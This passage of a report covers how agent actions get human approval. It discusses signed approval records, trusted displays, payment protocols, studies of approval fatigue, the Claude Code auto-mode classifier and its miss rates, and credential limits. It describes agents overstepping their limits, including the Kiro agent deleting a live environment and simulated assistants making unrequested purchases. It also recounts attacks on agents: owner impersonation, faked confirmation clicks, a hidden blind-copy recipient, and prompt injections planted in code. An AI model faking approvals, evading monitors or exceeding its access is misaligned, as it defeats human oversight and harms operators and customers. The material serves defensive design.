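1. It calculates H(record) and checks the manager's signature.
2. It checks that the rules version is current and the expiry time hasn't passed.
3. It calculates the hash of the file it is about to publish and compares it with the record.
4. It checks that nobody has used the one-time number, and marks it as used.
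5. It carries out the action described in the stored record.

The fourth step has to be indivisible. If the enforcement point looks up the number and only marks it as used afterward, two requests arriving together could both pass the check. After a crash between the last two steps, the number is used but the update may not have gone out. The enforcement point should then find out whether it did, and ask for a new approval if it can't tell.

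If the agent sends the details again at the last step, after the approval, it can change them. The safest design ignores this second copy and uses the record that the manager signed. Kodathala and colleagues' prototype does this, and also refuses the request if the agent's new details don't match the record.

Many common tools do neither. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that developers use to build and run agents. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure this, someone could change an action after a person had approved it. In five runtimes, restoring an earlier saved state let the same action run twice on one approval. The MCPoison flaw of 2025 was similar. Someone could change a configuration after a user had approved it, without the software requiring a new approval.

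According to the paper, none of the ten runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. These results describe the approval feature that each runtime provides, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. But a developer who only switches on "ask for approval" probably believes those gaps are already closed.

Tying approvals to actions is the dependable part of the design. Kodathala and colleagues simulated attacks that changed an action after approval or reused an old approval. These attacks always succeeded when the approval didn't name the action, and never succeeded against their prototype. They say they expected this, because a changed record doesn't match the approved one.

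### What a click proves

The record protects a decision after the manager has made it, but it doesn't help if the manager was shown a false description, as at Bybit. To prevent this, the company needs a trusted display, which is a screen that shows the record's contents using software the agent can't control.

The weakest way to get approval is to ask for it in the agent's own chat, with a question such as "Reply yes to continue". The agent writes the question, and anyone who can write in that chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from a two-week security exercise, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an outsider changed their display name to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the outsider as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

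An agent can fake a person's approval if the confirmation box appears on the computer it operates. If the agent can control the mouse, it can click the button, and if it can run programs, it can draw a box containing any text. The log entry for the click looks the same whether a manager or the agent made it.

Approval on a separate device is better evidence. Suppose the manager's phone holds a passkey, a private key that the phone uses only after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The enforcement point sends the phone a value to sign, called a challenge, that includes the hash of the approval record. The signature shows that somebody who could unlock the phone was present and that the phone signed this record. Software on the agent's computer can't produce that signature.

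The signature still doesn't prove that the manager saw the record. A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the manager sees only what the page requesting the signature shows. If the agent controls that page, it can show one update and have the phone sign another, which is the weakness that Bybit's attackers exploited. The enforcement point should therefore send the page straight to the phone.

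Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that a model of a protocol has none of a given kind. The proof that nothing runs without the person having approved it depends on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person can register the first passkey in their name.
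- The page shows the same record that it asks the phone to sign.

Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed. The assumption about registration is easy to overlook. If a new manager hasn't registered a phone yet, an agent that can register one in the manager's name can approve its own requests. The company should register each manager's device in person before adding that manager to the list of approvers.

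#### Who writes the description

Kodathala and colleagues also measured how much the source of the description matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The agent, controlled by an attacker, adds a blind copy to another address and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the request when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that was generated from the email itself and listed both recipients in its title.

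Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, whose messages contained placeholder text that the models reasonably found suspicious. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%. The experiment involved no human approvers, so it shows that the card contains what an approver needs but not how many managers would read it. The same caution applies to the simulated approvers. For one that always believed the agent's explanation, the trusted card did not reduce the share of attacks that succeeded (54%) until the researchers removed the explanation from the card.

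Generating a card that accurately shows the action takes some care. An attacker can fill a command with thousands of blank characters so that the harmful part falls off the screen, or name a field "Verified" to try to make it look like part of the form. Kodathala and colleagues tested the form for asking users questions in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went ahead when the user accepted.

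In these experiments, a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine stopped the same attacks as the separate phone did, apart from a few differences caused by another feature. Kodathala and colleagues call this a negative result, and explain that none of their tests let the agent tamper with that machine's display. The release agent runs commands on its machine all day, so its operator can't assume the display is safe from tampering. That assumption may hold for an agent that can only call a few fixed tools, in which case the phone mainly adds a signature that someone can check later.

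### Three existing schemes

Banks, signing services and now online shops have had to tie a person's consent to a particular transaction. Their rules differ in what the consent covers and how much they rely on trust.

#### EU payment rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls its version dynamic linking. When a customer makes a remote electronic payment, the payment provider must tell them the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the provider may accept a code only once. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen against tampering. Bybit's arrangements failed to meet this last requirement in substance.

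The regulation does not prescribe a technology for generating the code. Its preamble mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases, and the European Banking Authority has explained that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code. A customer may therefore approve a payment without producing a signature that an outsider could check later. That is tolerable when a regulated bank keeps the records, but a company supervising its own agent has no such third party to keep them.

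The regulation allows customers to approve a payment on the same phone they used to start it, provided that the payment provider uses separate secure environments on the phone and checks for tampering. These measures address malicious software, but they may do less when the owner has deliberately given an agent control of the phone. The drafters of a 2018 regulation had little reason to consider that situation.

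A provider may skip fresh approval for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payments of up to €30 within certain limits. The customer must still authenticate to create or change the list. For the release agent's cloud bills, the company could use such a list to fix the supplier's account in advance, but it would still need its own cap on the amount.

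The EU is replacing the laws behind these rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, and that most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

#### EU remote signing

Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, an advanced electronic signature must use a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control, and it must let anyone detect later changes to the signed document. The European standard for remote signing services, which keep customers' keys for them, has two levels of sole control. At the stricter level, the signer's authorisation covers the hash of the particular document, and a protected module checks this before the key signs anything. The Cloud Signature Consortium's standard includes an option to link authorisations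 to document hashes for the same purpose.

This covers more than the payment rules do, since a hash fixes every word of a contract, not just the price. It also gives the signer less help, because the provider may receive only the hash. The provider then can't show the document to anyone, and the signer has to rely on whatever software calculated the hash. Sole control also depends on the signer keeping the login and its confirmation codes where the agent can't use them.

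#### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by agents. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop AP2 into a shared standard (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026).

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires users to give consent on a "Trusted Surface", a display that must not rely on a language model. A purchase with the user present has four steps.

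1. The merchant signs a checkout, a statement of what it is selling and on what terms.
2. The agent prepares two mandates, one authorising the purchase and one authorising the payment. Each includes the hash of the merchant's checkout.
3. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, who signs.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase. The merchant verifies the purchase mandate and completes the sale.

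Linking the approval to the merchant's signed checkout improves on a code tied only to the amount and payee, because it prevents a dishonest agent from getting approval for a €900 laptop and then buying €900 of gift cards from the same shop.

Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* explains that this is meant for cases such as goods that sell out quickly. The user signs "open" mandates beforehand, which contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase instead of a particular checkout. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within the limits.

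An open mandate proves much less. If a user allows two concert tickets for up to $150 each, the signature shows that the user accepted those limits, but not that they would have wanted seats behind a pillar. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, so that it doesn't use one permission for several purchases. That rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so another party also needs to count the purchases.

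Kodathala and colleagues tried to alter payments beyond what the user had signed, and AP2 rejected every attempt. But two payments that were each within the budget could both pass and together exceed it, unless the developer had added code to keep a running total. They also noticed that AP2's sample display shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the mandate is tied to an identification number, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

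AP2 allows one company to play several or even all roles. A shop that supplies the agent, runs the Trusted Surface and processes the payment could follow the protocol exactly and still leave the user dependent on its honesty.

| | What the approval covers | What the person sees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment rules | One amount and payee, or a batch's total and its payees | The amount and payee | What the money is for, and payments exempt from approval |
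| EU remote signing, stricter level | The exact document | Whatever the signing software shows | Whether the signer read or understood the document |
| AP2, user present | One checkout and its payment | Both mandates, on a display without a language model | Whether the display identifies the payee clearly |
| AP2, user absent | Any purchase within stated limits | The limits only | Whether the user would have wanted this purchase |

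For its payments, the release agent's company could use most of AP2's arrangement for when the user is present, with the supplier's signed invoice replacing the checkout. Tying an approval to an exact software update is harder.

### Content that nobody can read

A finance manager can check a payee and an amount against an invoice in a few seconds, but a software update may contain 5,000 changed lines of code. A careful engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need nearly 17 hours to review them, and the company may want to release the update that afternoon. The hash in the approval record covers every line, so customers get the file the manager approved, but the manager may have approved it without reading any of it.

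Banks face a similar problem. For a batch of payments, EU rules link the authentication code to the total amount and the specified payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a batch file might contain thousands of different account numbers. The code can cover all of them, but no payer will check them one by one.

#### Summaries

A summary could help, but if the agent that wrote the code also writes the summary, the approver is again relying on the agent's description, with all the problems described above. A summary from a second model is somewhat better, particularly if that model comes from a different company. But the second model has to read the code, and a comment in the code could contain planted instructions to describe the change as routine maintenance.

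An ordinary program can produce a plainer, more reliable summary. It can list the changed files and any new outside components, internet addresses the changed software contacts, and permissions it requests. The agent can't persuade it to omit a file. However, an altered comparison in the function that checks passwords would appear only as one changed line in a familiar file. The summary can help an engineer decide where to look first, but it shouldn't replace reading the changes.

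Leaving out details can let more attacks through, even for short requests. Kodathala and colleagues compared their full card with one that showed only the payee and amount. With a simulated approver who sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded against the shorter card and 6% against the full one. The shorter card didn't show changes such as an email's extra recipient or altered text, so no approver could have objected to them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers assumed the approver's error rates.

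Reading a random sample doesn't help much either, because an attacker needs only one harmful line, and an engineer who reads 250 of the 5,000 lines has a 5% chance of seeing it. Sampling works well for faults spread throughout a batch.

#### Reproducible builds

Engineers review source code, but customers receive the finished program, which is practically unreadable. If the build is reproducible, several people can build the program on separate machines and compare hashes:

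H(agent's build) = H(engineer's build) = H(outside builder's build)

When they match, the manager knows that the file came from the reviewed source and that the release agent added nothing while building it. The approval record can then include the hashes of both the source and the program, so anyone can repeat the comparison later.

This turns the problem into one people can work on, but doesn't solve it. Builds of harmful source code match just as well as builds of good code. The builders may also share a weakness, such as a tampered compiler that adds the same hidden function on every machine. Getting identical files also takes work, because programs often include the build time or a folder name, and any such difference breaks the match. The work is probably worth doing for a company whose agent builds and signs updates unattended, since the alternative is to trust the agent's machine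 completely.

#### Independent decoding

Sometimes the content is short but unreadable, as it was at Bybit. A second program, preferably from a different supplier and on a different machine, can translate it into plain terms. If its translation doesn't match the first screen, the approver should stop.

Rivas and colleagues explain why this wasn't easy at Bybit. The devices that could display the transaction's fields could not interpret an instruction nested inside a field. A decoder would have needed information about what the called program did, and the attackers had written that program. They had given its function the same name and form as an ordinary transfer, so a decoder that relied on names would have reported a transfer of zero tokens.

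Their preferred remedy is to narrow what the wallet can do. If it could only make simple transfers, every transaction would have a short, readable description. The release agent's operator can apply the same idea. A payment request should have room for one payee and one amount. A change to the permission rules should appear as the old rule beside the new one. If the agent may run commands on the download server, the company could replace that access with a few named operations, such as publishing or withdrawing a version, because a free-form command can conceal almost any action.

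Source code is hard to handle this way because its purpose is to express actions that nobody listed in advance. The most practical course is to divide the approval of 5,000 lines into smaller reviews. Engineers could review 25 changes of about 200 lines each as the agent writes them, with a signed record for each change. At release time, a program outside the agent's control would check that the source contains exactly those changes and that the independent builds match. The manager would approve a list of the 25 reviewed changes, which is short enough for a person to read. The total reading time stays the same, but people who know each piece of work do the reading before anyone is waiting for the release. Two changes that are harmless separately can still be harmful together, and an attacker who knows how the reviews work would try to split the harm that way.

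## How well people judge the requests they approve

An approval record protects customers only if the manager would have refused a harmful update. The evidence on whether people refuse harmful requests is discouraging. Most of it comes from coding agents, whose users may face dozens of approval requests a day.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users to approve most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans, and by version 2.1.283 it was the default on all plans, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier (a second language model that judges whether an action is dangerous) takes over most of the approvals.

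Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the new default with an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

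| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands out of more than a thousand. People refused 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, probably because commands that a model rates as harmless also look harmless to people.

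Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who saw it after 50 or more other requests, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention as requests accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

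Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, may partly explain why the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. Fatigue doesn't explain those misses, but automation bias can affect someone who is fully rested. The agent was working, and the testers had no particular reason to expect it to do damage.

### What users do with real requests

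Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% if only one request in a thousand were harmful, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but they have evidently read it.

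Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

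Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live service's database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

### What the classifier misses

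Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an earlier version of the classifier, which reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the text of web pages and files to guard against prompt injection. A quick yes-or-no filter checks each action first, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

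On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, this version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier would treat the request as permission to do so. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

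The 17% isn't comparable to the 86% that people missed in the later experiment. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had noticed every one of them, though sometimes too late.

### Does the experiment justify the change?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents run longer without stopping, so it had a commercial interest in this result. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but the interest does justify looking at what the experiment left out.

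The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they lost nothing if they approved a command that deleted everything, and stopping to investigate would only have slowed them down. An engineer who would have to restore the database herself has more reason to read a command before approving it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people clicking through a stranger's tasks, but weaker evidence about a release manager who is accountable for the result.

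Anthropic's post gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. This is a small worry because the false alarm rate in March was 0.4%, although that figure comes from an earlier version of the classifier and different commands.

The flagged sessions are the weakest evidence because they weren't a random sample. Suppose each mode produced 20 seriously harmful sessions, and the safety system flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions. The harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

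Two outside companies also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all the injections without the classifier.

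The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation on prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything valuable.

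Anthropic has made a convincing case that a classifier judges routine commands better than a typical user does. It hasn't shown, and doesn't claim, that a classifier judges better than a careful person making an important decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it wrote in its March account that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review there.

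### Studies by other researchers

Researchers outside Anthropic have found that people do better, though still badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

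Participants who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model let eight required actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 brought no visible benefit, perhaps because 18 are too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. In 56 cases, participants had to decide on an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24. All three groups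 reported feeling in control, so an operator shouldn't rely on approvers' own sense of control.

How well people judge a request also depends on its content. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what came before. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

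They gave 80 volunteers one of four screens, with 20 people on each.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

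Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The arranged screen was also no better than the log for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one. The first row is still a warning for current products, because Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval requests in production show a raw command on a single line.

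Set side by side, these experiments suggest that people catch more when there is more to catch.

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Bad requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, arranged facts | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

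The tasks and participants differed too much for this to settle anything, and no single experiment varied how often violations occurred. But Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare. A well-behaved agent will very rarely commit one, so people may pay the least attention when approving requests from the most reliable agents.

Professionals describe the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in self-reports like these.

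### Fewer and larger decisions

The obvious response is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then tires:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r(n) is the chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth request. With C = 25, this chance is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a model had scored for risk. When all of them went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

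Turan's simulation shows how extra approvals could make a system less safe, but that result follows from an assumed decline in reviewers' accuracy, and Turan had no human data to set the numbers. Anthropic's testers were far from 100% accurate even at the start. If people miss most dangerous commands while fresh, cutting the number of requests won't be enough, and the remaining requests also need to be worth reading.

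A person can judge a plan or a finished release. The release manager can check whether this is the version the engineers finished on Tuesday, but someone asked to approve running a script named setup.py can tell almost nothing from the request about what the script will do. People rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they think about decisions of this size.

Approving a plan has its own risk, because a plan is vaguer than a command. "Tidy up the download server" could include deleting last year's versions, which some customers still need. A plan should therefore set limits that the enforcement point can check, such as which folders the agent may change, and any action outside those limits should need a new approval.

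Operators can also wait too long to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant practice as confirmation at the end, where the agent completes a whole task and the user inspects the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps. An early mistake can spoil everything built on it, so the release agent should ask before starting on a new version's installer and again before publishing.

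### Sorting requests by how easily people can undo them

If people can attend to only a few requests, operators should reserve those requests for actions they can't reverse. Auto mode already sorts actions roughly this way. It doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder, since the user can restore an earlier version of an edited file. Its classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar arrangement that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

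The release agent's company might use these tiers:

| How hard the action is to undo | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Running tests, or editing a file that has a saved earlier version | The agent, within fixed limits |
| Possible with some effort | Publishing a test version to the company's own staff | A classifier, which sends anything doubtful to an engineer |
| Hard or impossible | Publishing to customers, or paying a new supplier | People, using a signed approval record |

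The enforcement point, not the agent, has to assign the tier, and it can't rely on the command's name alone. The same delete command can be trivial or permanent, depending on whether the file has a backup. A rule that allows every Python program allows almost anything, so auto mode ignores such rules even when users have set them.

Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. In the auditor example, no step looks irreversible until the email is sent, and even that goes to an approved recipient. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this problem. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor records which files it came from, so it can trace report.csv to the raw invoices no matter how often the agent copies or renames it. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 16 when it had no record of those steps.

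When the monitor could block actions, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks. The method needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case cut harmless completions to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person with a note of what is missing, which seems a better use of an approver's time than reviewing a stream of routine commands.

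Sorting also changes how often an approver sees a dangerous request. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A person who reviewed them all would see one dangerous request per thousand. A classifier with Anthropic's published rates would block about 9 of the dangerous requests and 40 harmless ones. If those 49 went to a person, nearly one in five would be dangerous, so the person would have good reason to read each one. Nobody would review the remaining dangerous request, so the agent still needs fixed limits on what it can reach.

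### Measuring attention with planted requests

Airport security managers sometimes insert images of weapons into the scanner to test their staff, and Anthropic's experiment used the same method. An operator can run such tests continuously. The enforcement point occasionally creates a request that the approver should refuse, such as a payment to an account whose number differs by one digit from the supplier's. It records the approver's answer and discards the request, so a mistaken approval has no effect. The agent must have no part in creating these tests.

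Planted bad requests need to resemble real attacks, or approvers will learn to recognise only the tests. The operator should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests, so that an approver can't get a perfect score by refusing everything odd. Planted requests may make approvers more attentive, because they expect a bad one occasionally, but the experiments described here didn't test this.

Mixing in test requests works best where requests are frequent. If an engineer handles 20 a day and one in 50 is a test, the company collects about two results a week. After ten weeks with no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the engineer misses fewer than 14% of requests like the tests. At that rate, a manager who approves one release a week would see about one test a year. The company would learn more from an occasional exercise with a deliberately flawed release, which it could discuss with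 the manager afterwards.

### Time to refuse

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds per request on the best screen. At that rate, a hundred requests take 55 minutes, not counting time to investigate doubtful ones. An operator that sends an engineer a hundred requests a day without freeing an hour for them has effectively decided that nobody will read them. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

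The release manager needs to be able to refuse without proving that something is wrong, and silence should count as a refusal. The company can plan releases a day ahead, so that a refusal causes an afternoon's delay rather than a broken promise to customers. It can also keep the engineer who wrote the change from repeatedly asking the manager for an answer.

Yan proposes that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This saves the user a click, but it treats silence as consent, so it would be a bad choice for anything in the bottom tier.

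Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the manager refuses to let the agent delete the old installers, but the software reports only that the command failed, the agent may look for another way to delete them. The manager should be able to rule out the deletion itself, and the enforcement point should apply that decision to later requests. But software shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule without asking, because someone who has clicked "yes" forty times may simply be tired.

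### When a model replaces the approver

When a classifier approves an action, no person has decided to allow that particular action. People still choose to use the classifier, write some of its rules and can switch it off. They have delegated the individual decision, just as they delegated the work to the agent, and the operator should describe it that way. A log entry should read "allowed by classifier", with the version and the rules in force, because "approved" would mislead whoever investigates an accident.

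A manager who approves a bad release can explain what she believed, and the company can hold her responsible. A classifier that approves requests in her place can only produce text about its decision, and it isn't independent of the agent if one company supplies both. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant requests is often a reviewing model that users have little or no control over.

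Letting a classifier approve routine commands takes away little human authority. A person who approves 97% of requests and misses six of every seven dangerous ones wasn't exercising much authority, and the classifier stops most of the damage. Auto mode also leaves some decisions to people. The classifier's instructions forbid it to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

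A classifier should be able to block a release to customers but not to approve one, because removing the human decision would defeat the purpose of the keys and approval records.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring and much of policing. The release agent probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants generally would be.

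Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
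- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. An operator could apparently let a classifier handle routine ones, as long as people could still monitor the system, overrule it and stop it.

The duty on automation bias requires less than the experiments suggest people need. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed knew they had become less careful, but knowing this had not solved the problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people with agents that attackers had turned against them, and found that awareness of risk often failed to change what people did. Test results for the actual approvers would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

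These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such systems are most common. A company that runs agents should likewise have approvers decide separately. A second manager who sees that the first has already approved a release has a reason not to read it,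 so the company should hide each manager's answer until both have decided.

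## Delegated credentials: limits, expiry and withdrawal

An agent does most of its work without asking for approval, even if people approve every important request. For that work it uses a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a short piece of data that a service accepts as permission). The credential's limits determine how much damage the agent can do between approvals. Two accidents show what happens when those limits are too wide.

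### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it. That engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

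Amazon rejects much of this. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and says it was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) broader than expected.

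The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but their accounts of its access are compatible. Kiro could delete the environment because it was working under the engineer's role, which allowed deletion. It had no separate credential that would have ruled this out. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and a narrower credential would have helped with any of them. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

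### The Replit deletion

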